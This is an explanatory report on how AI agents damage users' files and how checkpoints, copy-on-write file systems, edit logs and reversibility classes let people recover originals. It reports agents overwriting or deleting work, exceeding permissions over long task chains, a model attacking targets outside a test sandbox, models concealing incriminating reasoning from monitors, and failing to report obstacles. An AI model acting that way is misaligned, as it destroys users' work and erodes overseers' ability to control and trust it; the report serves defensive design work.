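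Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar but more general guidance. It says Claude should be especially careful about potentially destructive actions, because stopping to ask a person is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer takes a lot of time, it suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible so that it can keep working. OpenAI's text is more concrete because it mentions backups, but both leave the model to decide what the situation calls for.

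### Training against a simulated user

OpenAI has also trained its coding agents to avoid one specific kind of loss. According to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. An agent that finds a paragraph it didn't write may mistake it for an error and restore the version it remembers.

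To correct this, OpenAI had another model play the user during reinforcement learning. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it finished without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex command-line program telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

To check the result, OpenAI built a test that measures the share of cases in which a model avoids destructive actions. Scores rose slowly at first, from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76 for the next three models. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first with the new training, scored 0.88. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement but pointed out that the model still failed in 12% of cases.

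The training probably caused much of the jump, but its exact share is unclear. OpenAI introduced the extra instructions at the same time, and later said it had used additional cautious prompting when testing its earlier models. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reminding the model to be cautious rather than from a lasting change in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training the model to revert its own changes after a long stretch of work while protecting those of a simulated user. To do this, the model has to keep track of who made each change. GPT-5.5 did much better at this task than GPT-5.4. But when OpenAI simulated the model's use by its own staff, treating existing work as its own was one of the faults that became more common. If the surrounding software kept an edit log showing who made each change, the model wouldn't have to keep track itself.

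### Caution and usefulness

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work without relying on extra prompts urging caution, while also working more independently. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's test deliberately places user changes and data in the way of the agent's task.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
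| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI calls Sol's first score "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. The card doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 had its cautious prompting in this comparison. If it did, removing that prompting may explain the difference.

The second column matters because an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 1.00 in the first. Sol left the user's work alone but failed the task in 39% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 44%. In the runs where they left the user's work alone, Sol completed the task 53% of the time and GPT-5.5 50%. Sol was therefore somewhat more likely to act and somewhat more likely to overwrite something, and the two effects cancelled out in the combined score.

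OpenAI doesn't want its models to avoid risk by asking about everything. The same card describes a test for agents that ask for permission when the task is already clear, which OpenAI treats as a way of avoiding the work. Training has to discourage both risky actions and unnecessary questions, and reducing one can increase the other.

These scores don't establish that progress stopped at 0.88, because scores from different cards may not be comparable. OpenAI warns against such comparisons in the GPT-5.6 card because its datasets, graders and other details change. The warning appears beside a different benchmark, on disallowed content, but the reason applies here too, especially since the prompting changed.

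These scores also don't measure whether an agent keeps originals. In the training OpenAI describes, GPT-5.3-Codex earned its reward by not reverting the user's edits, not by saving a copy of the file it was asked to change. An agent could earn that reward in full and still get two payments wrong when asked to rewrite a ledger, leaving the user no original to check them against.

### Whether training can carry a guarantee

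GPT-6 Astra is the strongest evidence so far that training can work. OpenAI used a large and varied set of worked examples to teach it the Model Spec, and also taught it common sense for acting through tools. It took no destructive actions in the adversarial office tasks, with or without a confirmation policy. On another internal benchmark, which covers difficult business situations such as data deletion, OpenAI found unintended outcomes 89% less often than with Sol. However, OpenAI was already using that benchmark while it trained the model.

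However, an agent that destroys nothing in 1,000 independent test runs could still have a true rate of destructive actions as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company whose 1,000 employees each set the agent 20 tasks a day would see about 60 destructive actions a day. To show that the rate was below one in a million, OpenAI would need about three million runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble what users do.

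OpenAI makes a similar point in Astra's system card, which it revised six days after the model's release to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The test didn't involve lost files, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. But the result shows that a model's restraint can depend heavily on how a task is worded, and that even clear wording didn't prevent every attack.

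Longer work can make agents more likely to exceed their permissions. OpenAI tested Astra in "dots", its always-on agents, by giving it a chain of related tasks whose permissions changed without the user pointing this out. Astra moderately exceeded its permission in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. One of OpenAI's examples of a moderate violation is editing a shared document. None of the violations was severe by OpenAI's definition, which includes substantial loss, but someone might still need the original after an unwanted edit of this kind.

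Even a larger set of tests would not solve a more basic problem. Training affects what an agent tries to do, so it helps only with changes that the agent recognises as irreversible. It would not have prevented the July deletions, which involved a mistake about a folder's location, and it would not stop a model from introducing a wrong figure without detecting it. The low-impact penalties have the same weakness when an agent uses them to plan, because the agent calculates the penalty from its own model of the world. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models of the gridworlds, but an agent working on someone's computer has no perfect model of it.

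A second model that reads the agent's reasoning might catch some of the deliberate cases. Sol was fairly easy to monitor for deletions because it described its plans more openly than GPT-5.5 had. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the newer model is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The agent's final report may not reveal what its reasoning leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, reports that the latest models take fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle such as a missing file.

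Training alone therefore can't guarantee that the original will survive. Saving a copy before each change requires no judgement, so ordinary software can do it every time, even if the model misjudges the file. Training is more useful for decisions that ordinary software can't make, such as whether a user who asked for a tidier folder wanted anything deleted.

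## What makes an agent's edit reversible in practice?

An agent's edit is reversible in practice if someone saved a complete copy beforehand, the agent can't delete that copy, and restoring it won't erase work done since. Most undo features in current agents fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The most common gap is that agents usually copy files before changing them with their own editing tools, but often don't before changing them through the shell, the program that runs typed commands such as `rm`.

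### A copy before each write

Coding agents' saved states are called checkpoints. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates one each time the user sends a message and saves the files that Claude then changes with its editing tools. The user can later pick a message from a menu and restore those files to their state at that point. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

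Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, can take a snapshot of the whole project folder whenever the user approves a change by a file tool, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. The snapshots go into a hidden repository of Git, the version control program that most programmers use, so they don't interfere with the user's own Git history. Restoring a snapshot returns every file in the project to its state at that moment, including files the agent never touched. The feature is off by default, and the user has to edit a settings file to turn it on.

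Cursor's agent automatically saves a checkpoint of all modified files before "significant changes", according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). In an older version of the documentation, Cursor warns that checkpoints track only the agent's changes, not the user's own, and that Cursor deletes them automatically. Sessions that run on a remote computer have no restore button. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, this is by design, because the changes aren't in the user's local folder.

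These three products are mainly for programmers. Claude Cowork, which people use for ordinary documents, relies on its approval prompt for deletions and on the user's own backups.

### Changes made through the shell

Anthropic warns that Claude Code can't rewind changes made by shell commands. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* limits tracking to the three tools that write files, edit files and edit notebooks. Google lists only file tools as triggers for a snapshot and doesn't explain what happens with shell commands. Tabnine, whose terminal agent has almost the same restore feature as Google's, says that only file-modifying tools trigger a checkpoint. IBM warns that its agent, Bob, doesn't create a checkpoint before running a command. Cline, however, saves a snapshot after every command as well as every edit.

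| Agent | When it saves | What it saves | Changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user message | Files changed with its editing tools | Not covered |
| Gemini CLI | Before each change by a file tool, if switched on | The whole project | Covered only if an earlier snapshot exists |
| Cursor | Before significant changes | Files the agent modified | Unclear |
| IBM Bob | At the start of a task and before file changes | The project | Covered only if an earlier snapshot exists |
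| Cline | After each edit and each command | The project | Covered |

A snapshot of the whole project gives partial protection when a script damages files. Suppose Gemini CLI edits one text file at 2:00 and runs a script at 2:10 that empties forty others. The 2:00 snapshot includes those forty files, so the user can restore them and loses only the changes made in those ten minutes. In the same situation, Claude Code would have no copy of any file that its editing tools hadn't touched.

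This gap matters most for the jobs that people without technical training are likely to request. The editing tools mainly write text, so a coding agent asked to crop 200 photographs or convert a folder of old documents will normally write a short script and run it. Under Claude Code's rules, the checkpoints would not contain any of those files.

In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, forum user _Z11 reports that the agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity ran a script that emptied the files, and that the Undo button then did nothing and showed no error message. The person who replied on Google's forum couldn't reproduce the problem, so the user's account is the only evidence.

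*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In 77 of them, the shell let an agent get round rules that applied only to its built-in tools. Among incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People seldom post about losses they fixed quickly, so the unrecoverable share of all losses is probably lower.

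### A log that contains the old content

An operation log can combine an edit log with saved copies. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one in OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent creates, modifies or deletes a file with its tools, OPENDEV records the type of operation, the file's location, the time and the file's content just before the change. The undo command reverses the latest operation by deleting a file the agent created, restoring the old content of a file it modified, or recreating a file it deleted.

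The working log holds only 50 operations and drops the oldest first. If an agent rewrites 200 letters one by one, the user can undo only the last 50. Bui found that users rarely need to go back more than a dozen or so operations. This is plausible for programmers, who run their code soon after each change, but much less plausible for someone who finds a wrong figure in a ledger months later.

OPENDEV also writes the log to disk, but the agent keeps working if the write fails. That is reasonable for a convenience feature. If agents were required to keep originals, the software would have to confirm that a copy exists before the agent could edit a file.

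The log misses changes made through the shell, so OPENDEV also takes Git snapshots of the project at each step that modifies files. To undo a step, it compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ. A scheduled clean-up prunes snapshot data after seven days.

### Copy-on-write snapshots

Zhong and colleagues argue that the file system should save the originals, because every change to a file has to pass through it, whichever tool or command the agent uses. They built YoloFS, a file system that uses *copy-on-write*, meaning it copies a file only when a program is about to change it.

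When an agent opens `ledger.txt` to edit it, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and directs the agent's reads and writes to the copy, leaving the original unchanged. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides the name from the agent and leaves the real file in place. Renaming a file changes only a table entry, so even a large video can be renamed without copying it. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command. The next edit to the ledger then makes a new copy, so the version from before that edit is kept. At the end, the user reviews the list of changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them, neither of which the agent can do.

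In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three the changes appeared to fit the task, but YoloFS still held them back for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed the user's attention less. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that also handles changes it can't hold back, either by blocking them or by recording that they can't be undone.

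Holding changes back until the user approves them protects the originals only until that approval, when the new versions replace them. A user who reviews 300 changed files is unlikely to spot two altered payments. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, instead applies each change at once and stores what each command replaced in a separate layer. The user can go on working, undo one command much later without undoing those that followed, or restore only some of the files it changed. This works better for damage the user misses because the originals survive the review, but the storage stays in use until the user gives up the ability to undo.

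### Version history

Version history in cloud storage works no matter which program changed the file. If a script overwrites a letter in a synced folder, the service can record a new version as it would after a manual edit. This makes it possible to undo many shell-command changes that would otherwise be hard to reverse. The old version is also stored on the provider's servers, so a careless `rm` on the laptop can't erase it.

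However, the service can restore only versions that were uploaded to it. If the user writes two pages offline and the agent rewrites the file before the next upload, the service never receives the original. It also has no history for files outside the synced folder. Time limits apply too. Apple, for example, keeps deleted photos for 30 days.

Large jobs are also difficult to undo. Zhong and colleagues object that per-file versions don't group the changes from one agent session, so a user whose agent rearranged 3,000 files may have to find the right version of each. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot of a whole folder tree at once. That solves the grouping problem, but the snapshot mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's, so rolling back may discard the user's unrelated work.

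### Five classes of reversibility

In a study published on 17 November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes by what someone could do to undo them, assuming the action succeeds as requested.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example with a file | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a letter | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded prior state | Editing a private letter after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
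| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Replacing a lost PDF by exporting it again | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a folder | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Deleting the only copy, or emailing it to a stranger | Never act alone |

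An action is R1 only if it meets the study's three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen the change. Saving a copy can therefore change an action's class. Overwriting the only copy of a letter is R4, but it becomes R1 if the other two conditions hold and the software confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. The classifier only checks for that confirmation, so other software has to make the copy and restore it.

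Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Their draft registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible, and only 15% are restorable. These figures reflect judgements about what the tools can do, not how agents use them.

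The labels are also uncertain. AI helped to draft them, and the only reviewer was Sufi, one of the two authors, who rated 148 tools. For 139 of these, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Even so, he agreed with the draft on only 75 tools and rated 67 as harder to undo. His sample included all 31 tools in R1, and he kept only one there. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would restore the original state, but it suggests that the label "restorable" deserves particular suspicion.

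Many tools already come with simple hints from their makers, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare these hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the hints and labels led to different classes for 118 of them. The hints cannot express compensation.

To estimate how often a policy based on the classes would interrupt people, the researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. No one attacked the agent in 1,209 of the runs. The others contained planted instructions meant to hijack it, and in 29 of those the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action.

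| Policy | Approval prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions that triggered a prompt, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every action that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 29 |
| Reversibility Classes, with saved copies | 1,903 | 29 |

The classes caught 11 more attacks than asking before every write, but required nine more prompts. All 11 depend on the modelling choice to treat visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. Without that choice, the classes caught 18 attacks. Nobody answered these prompts either, so the replay can't show whether a user would have refused the attack.

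Saved copies removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs, but this is weak evidence about work on a home computer. About 92% of those runs simulated customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, where agents rarely edit files. Only one file change in the ordinary runs met the conditions for a saved copy.

An action's name can also be a poor guide to its class. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft, reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered text from a formatted editor. An agent drafting a letter in a browser could lose it by closing the tab, and whether the user could recover it would depend on the browser and editor.

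### Compensation

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish compensation from exact reversal. An agent can't unsend an email but can send a correction, and it can cancel a ticket but may have to pay a fee. They prove that once an agent has taken an action that can only be compensated for and the user wants something else, some loss is unavoidable, however well the agent plans. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means designers can't rely on better models to solve the problem. They have to provide tools whose effects are reversible, or have the agent postpone the steps that aren't. For example, an agent that converts a contract and emails it to a client should let the user check the conversion before sending it.

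Compensation can look like restoration to anyone who doesn't compare the files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to preserve six image files, deliberately broken to test whether a program would reject them. The agent ran a script in the wrong mode and overwrote them with valid images. It later made new broken files, which the program also rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals.

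Restoring files can also hide what an agent has done elsewhere. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, imagine an agent buying one laptop for a school. It saves its state, authorises payment to one supplier, then restores that state to compare another supplier. The restored files contain no trace of the payment, so the agent may order a second laptop. The remedy is a record of outside actions that restoring doesn't erase and the agent can't alter. Restoring files therefore shouldn't also return the edit log to an earlier version.

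Software can also look for a way back before it lets the agent act. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person describe in advance how to undo each tool's effects. Before each call that would change something, POLAR assembles a sequence of undo steps $\pi$, gives each step $u$ a score $\phi(u)$ from 0 to 1, and takes the lowest:

$$\phi_{\text{POLAR}}(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

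An action with an exact inverse scores $w$, the person's confidence in the description. An action that can only be undone by a compensating step scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the share of value lost, and an irreversible action scores 0. In a hypothetical plan to rename a report and convert it to a PDF, the rename might score 0.95. The conversion, with the same confidence and a loss of 0.3, would score $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$. POLAR would block this plan because it rejects anything below 0.80.

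Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models in three fields. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. In the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but stronger models often did worse. One model's score in the retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These results show that refusing every action without a clear inverse can make an agent much less useful. They don't show whether the refusals were worth it, because the scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented. For files, a saved copy supplies the inverse, which avoids much of the conflict between preventing harm and completing tasks.

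### Agents that undo their own work

Reversibility can also help an agent finish its task. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind system saves the agent's working folder and its context (the text the model works from) each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong.

On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only carry on from its mistakes and 87.8% with AgentRewind, which restores both the agent's context and its files. In a separate test on 50 runs that had already failed, AgentRewind rescued 30%, while carrying on from the same point rescued 8%. Restoring the context but not the files reduced success on the 82 tasks to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% achieved without rewinding. An agent whose context no longer matches its files may be worse off than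 one that carries on from its mistakes.

After each failed submission in the tests, an automatic checker described the first unmet requirement. This helped the agent a great deal in noticing its errors, but someone's folder of letters has no such checker. AgentRewind also restores only the working folder, so it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services.

Few systems for long-running agents offer anything similar. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents' memory and other lasting state and found that only 27, about 6%, provide any form of rollback. That number includes reverting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, and Ding and colleagues believe the last is rarer still. The survey is mostly about what agents remember, so it doesn't measure how many file-editing agents lack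 an undo feature.

### Conditions for a usable saved copy

**The software must save the copy before the change.** A copy from the start of the session lacks whatever the user has typed since. Cline takes snapshots often, but because it takes them after each step, it may still miss some of the user's work. If the user edits a paragraph between steps and the agent then overwrites it, the user's version is in neither the snapshot from the previous step nor the one taken after the overwrite. Saving the file immediately before each write avoids this, provided that the software also keeps the earliest copy.

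**The copy must be complete.** Programmers give Git a list of files to ignore, often large or sensitive ones. OPENDEV's snapshots leave out these ignored files, and someone on Cursor's forum asked the company this summer to include them in checkpoints. Claude Code doesn't restore files that the project reaches through certain kinds of link, and it usually doesn't undo edits by sub-agents. A complete copy also has to cover more than the project folder. In Zhong and colleagues' analysis, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks did harm outside it.

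**The agent must be unable to delete the copy.** Gemini CLI and OPENDEV keep their snapshots in hidden folders inside the user's home directory. A command that deletes the home directory, like those in July, would delete both the work and the snapshots, just as PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. Git has the same weakness because it keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. The copies need to be somewhere the agent doesn't have permission to delete them, such as a store that accepts new files from the agent but lets only the user remove them.

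**Restoring the copy must not erase later work.** Waghmare and Sufi's file tests included restoring the whole copy, merging, and a more cautious method that restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
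| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stopped and left the file alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stopped and left the file alone | Stopped and left the file alone |

A three-way merge needs a copy of the file as it was just after the agent finished to separate the agent's changes from the colleague's. The software should therefore keep that version as well as the original. The simpler check in the third column needs only a checksum of the agent's version.

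Undoing an agent's edit can erase work that someone else did afterward, even when it restores the original state. In one of the study's database tests, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo step deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, but the other person's row was gone. In a test with Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit instead removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. Like the file tests, these show that such losses can happen, but not how often.

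Merging works for text but seldom for photographs, because two edits to the same picture usually affect the same pixels. Saving the restored original beside the current file, under a new name, works for every format and erases nothing. The user then has to choose between two files for each photograph, which is manageable for a few photographs but a considerable nuisance for three thousand.

The undo feature can also destroy files. In *File created in Agent chat gets unexpectedly deleted after Undo All*, a reply on Cursor's forum confirms a bug that deleted a whole agent-created file when a user undid changes to it. In *Bug report* (2026), a Cursor user writes that a restart on 31 July blanked hundreds of project files within seconds, and that the changes appeared in the program's history as "Undo Create Diff". Another user, in *Remote-SSH reconnect triggers mass Undo Create Diff*, describes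 similar deletions after a lost connection and says an earlier episode affected files edited by hand. The evidence for the two mass deletions is the users' own accounts.

An undo is another edit, so the version it replaces needs to be saved too. Replit, which makes a tool for building apps with an agent, lets users roll forward after rolling back, so someone who restores the wrong version can return to the one they had.

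## What does keeping originals cost in storage and attention?

Keeping originals costs less than a cent for most text documents and a few dollars a year for a large photo library. It becomes expensive with video, or when the extra copies force someone to buy a bigger storage plan. Approval prompts, the usual alternative, take up no storage, but they use a lot of the user's attention and catch few mistakes.

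### Prices in late 2026

Storage has become much more expensive. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, writes that he bought a 20-terabyte drive for $249.99 in November 2024 and that the same shop now sells the same drive for $549.99. The price per terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) rose from $12.50 to $27.50. He paid $18 per terabyte in 2018, so disk space now costs about 50% more than it did eight years ago.

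Other Black Friday offers were similar. A comparable 20-terabyte drive cost $549, its lowest price of the year, according to Bendle (2026), in *20TB WD Elements external HDD is at its lowest price this year*. Clark (2026), in *Seagate 16TB Expansion is the cheapest big-brand HDD at $400*, found a slightly better rate of $25 per terabyte. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, blames demand from AI data centres for higher drive prices. Prices of solid-state drives, the kind in most laptops, have risen even more, by 220% according to the headline of Warwick (2026), *State of play*.

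Cloud storage prices have risen less uniformly. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Apple One wird attraktiver* that Apple raised its prices in eight countries in July, including Japan and Turkey but not Germany. In the United States, Apple's *iCloud+* page lists 50 gigabytes at $0.99 a month, 200 gigabytes at $2.99, 2 terabytes at $9.99 and 6 terabytes at $29.99.

### Photographs, a document and a video

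Suppose a photograph takes up 4 megabytes, a text document 100 kilobytes, and 4K video 50 megabits per second. These are round figures, and real files can be several times larger or smaller, with the cost changing in proportion. An hour of video then takes up

$$\frac{50 \text{ megabits} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{8 \text{ bits per byte}} = 22{,}500 \text{ megabytes} = 22.5 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

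If an agent edits 15,000 photographs once each, keeping the originals takes 60 gigabytes, or about 4 megabytes per photograph. If it revises a document twenty times and the software keeps a full copy of every earlier version, those copies take 2 megabytes, averaging 100 kilobytes each.

The table spreads a disk price of $27.50 per terabyte over five years, because Kretzschmar replaces his drives at about that age. The cloud price is half a cent per gigabyte per month, Apple's rate for 2 terabytes. "For good" means 30 years at today's prices.

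| What the user keeps | Where | 30 days | One year | For good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals of 15,000 photographs (60 GB) | Disk | $0.03 | $0.33 | $9.90 |
| | Cloud | $0.30 | $3.60 | $108 |
| Twenty versions of a document (2 MB) | Either | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent | Under 1 cent |
| Original of one hour of 4K video (22.5 GB) | Disk | $0.01 | $0.12 | $3.71 |
| | Cloud | $0.11 | $1.35 | $40 |

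Even after the price rise, these are small sums. But people buy cloud storage in fixed amounts, so the table understates what some of them would pay. Someone with 150 gigabytes of files on the 200-gigabyte plan has no room for another 60 gigabytes. Moving up to 2 terabytes costs $7 more a month, or $84 a year, instead of the $3.60 in the table.

A short retention period greatly reduces the cost, because the user needs the larger storage plan for only a month. The agent could also edit 1,500 photographs a month and delete each batch's saved copies after 30 days, which would limit the extra space to about 6 gigabytes. With an external disk, the user doesn't need a larger plan, provided they plug the disk in.

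Storage use also depends on how many copies the software keeps. If it keeps one original per file for each task, the saved copies from that task can't take up more space than the files did at the start. If it saves a full copy before every change, the total has no such limit, and an agent that re-encodes a video ten times would leave 225 gigabytes of copies.

### When old and new versions can share space

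A file system stores a file in blocks, often about 4 kilobytes each, and keeps a separate list of where those blocks are. Two versions of a file can share any block that is the same in both. Renaming a photograph changes only its directory entry, so the old and new versions share every block, and keeping both takes almost no extra storage.

Sharing blocks between versions saves less space when an edit shifts the data. Soules, Goodson and colleagues, in *Metadata Efficiency in Versioning File Systems*, give the example of inserting a single byte at the start of a file. Every later byte shifts by one place, so no block matches its old version and the system stores two full copies. A system that compares the versions byte by byte would store only the new byte and a short description of the change.

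Neither method helps much when an agent brightens a photograph and saves it again as a JPEG. Brightening changes nearly every pixel's value, and JPEG compression then turns the new values into a different sequence of bits. A 4-megabyte photograph fills about 1,000 blocks, and probably very few of them would match those in the original.

| Change to a 4 MB photograph | Extra space with shared blocks | Extra space with byte-by-byte comparison |
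|---|---|---|
| Rename it | Almost none | Almost none |
| Insert a caption near the start of the file | Up to 4 MB | About the length of the caption |
| Brighten it and save it as a new JPEG | About 4 MB | About 4 MB |

The figures in this table are inferred from how the methods work, not measured. They suggest that editing a photograph takes the least storage when the software leaves the original unchanged and saves the adjustments as instructions, as Lightroom does, because the original is then the only full-sized copy.

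### Measured overheads

Computer scientists have built file systems that save old versions automatically. In *Deciding when to forget in the Elephant file system* (1999), Santry, Feeley and colleagues argued that disks had become cheap enough for a file system to protect people from their own mistakes. To estimate how much space the old versions would take, they recorded activity on a server used by about a dozen researchers at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories.

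Over one working week, programs wrote an average of 112 megabytes a day to that server. About 1.4 megabytes a day, or 1.3%, went to files that seemed to need old versions. The rest went to files that a computer can recreate or that nobody would miss, such as program output and temporary data. At 1.4 megabytes a day, a year of old versions for the whole group would fill about half a gigabyte of disk space, which costs one to two cents today.

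The 1.3% figure doesn't carry over to a modern home computer. Santry and colleagues sorted files by rough rules, such as name endings, and the researchers didn't have phones full of photographs and video. Agents also mostly edit files that people care about. But the finding suggests that software can save a great deal of space by skipping temporary files.

In *A Versatile and User-Oriented Versioning File System*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Wright and colleagues (2004) measured the space old versions take up by copying 128 snapshots of a program's source code, covering ten years of work, into their file system, Versionfs. The latest version took up 9.9 megabytes. The table shows the total space including old versions, first with up to 64 versions of each file and then with a limit of 140 kilobytes on each file's old versions.

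| How Versionfs stored old versions | Up to 64 versions per file | Up to 140 KB per file |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 141.6 MB | 33.7 MB |
| Compressed copies | 44.5 MB | 27.5 MB |
| Changed blocks only | 127.4 MB | 37.0 MB |

Storing only the changed blocks took just 10% less space than storing full copies, because a small change near the start of a file altered all the blocks after it. Compression saved much more. It works well on text but would do little for photographs and video, which are already compressed. Even the full copies would cost less than half a cent to store on a disk today.

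Versionfs also checked whether a file's contents had changed before saving a version. Without that check, the full copies would have taken 370.7 megabytes instead of 141.6. The same check would help with an agent that rewrites 3,000 files but changes the content of only 40.

Versionfs didn't slow ordinary use much. Building a program took 1% to 4% longer. A test that imitated a busy mail server took about twice as long with full copies and almost ten times as long with compression, so a heavily used server would need a more careful design.

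Soules and colleagues had earlier estimated that a system could keep every version of every file for several weeks in about 20% of its storage capacity. Their estimate was based on several real workplaces and is probably the most useful of these figures for a 30-day rule. But someone who works with video all day would fill that 20% much sooner.

### Which versions to drop

Elephant offers four policies, which the user can set for each file or folder:

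- Keep One saves no old versions.
- Keep All saves every version.
- Keep Safe saves every version for a fixed period, such as seven days, so that the user can undo any recent change.
- Keep Landmarks does the same, but also keeps the most important versions for the long term.

Under Keep Safe, the seven-day period starts when someone replaces or deletes a version, however old that version is. If an agent overwrites a 2015 photograph today, the original stays available for the full seven days. A rule that deleted any copy older than seven days would remove the original at once.

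To find landmarks, Santry and colleagues looked at when people edit. They noticed that many files change in short bursts separated by long quiet periods, and they suggest keeping the last version from each burst. This suits agents well because the last version from the user's own burst of work is the original.

Versionfs limits the versions it keeps by number, age and space, and each limit has a minimum and a maximum. A user might keep between 10 and 100 versions and between two and five days of history. The minimums take priority, and when the system has to drop versions, it starts with the oldest.

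Dropping the oldest version first is a bad rule for agents because it discards the original before any of the agent's intermediate drafts. Limits on the number of versions are especially risky, since programs can save a file far more often than people do. When Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues built one program, 15 files went through between 11 and 1,631 versions each. A limit of 100 versions per file could have deleted some of the originals before the build finished. It would be safer to protect the original for the whole retention period and drop the versions in between.

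### Undo and approval prompts

An approval prompt interrupts the user before every action, even a harmless one, and before anyone can see the result. Undo takes up the user's time only when something has gone wrong, and the user can then inspect the damaged file. Frequent prompts also encourage users to click "Allow" out of habit, which makes the rare important prompt easier to miss.

Suppose an agent makes $N$ edits and a share $h$ of them are harmful. Let $q$ be the chance that the user stops a harmful edit at the prompt, and $d$ the chance that the user notices the damage while a saved copy still exists. The number of harmful edits that remain is

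$$N h (1 - q) \text{ with prompts}, \qquad N h (1 - d) \text{ with saved copies}.$$

Saved copies therefore leave less damage whenever $d$ is larger than $q$. They also save time. Answering a prompt before each of 3,000 edits, at five seconds per prompt, would take the user more than four hours.

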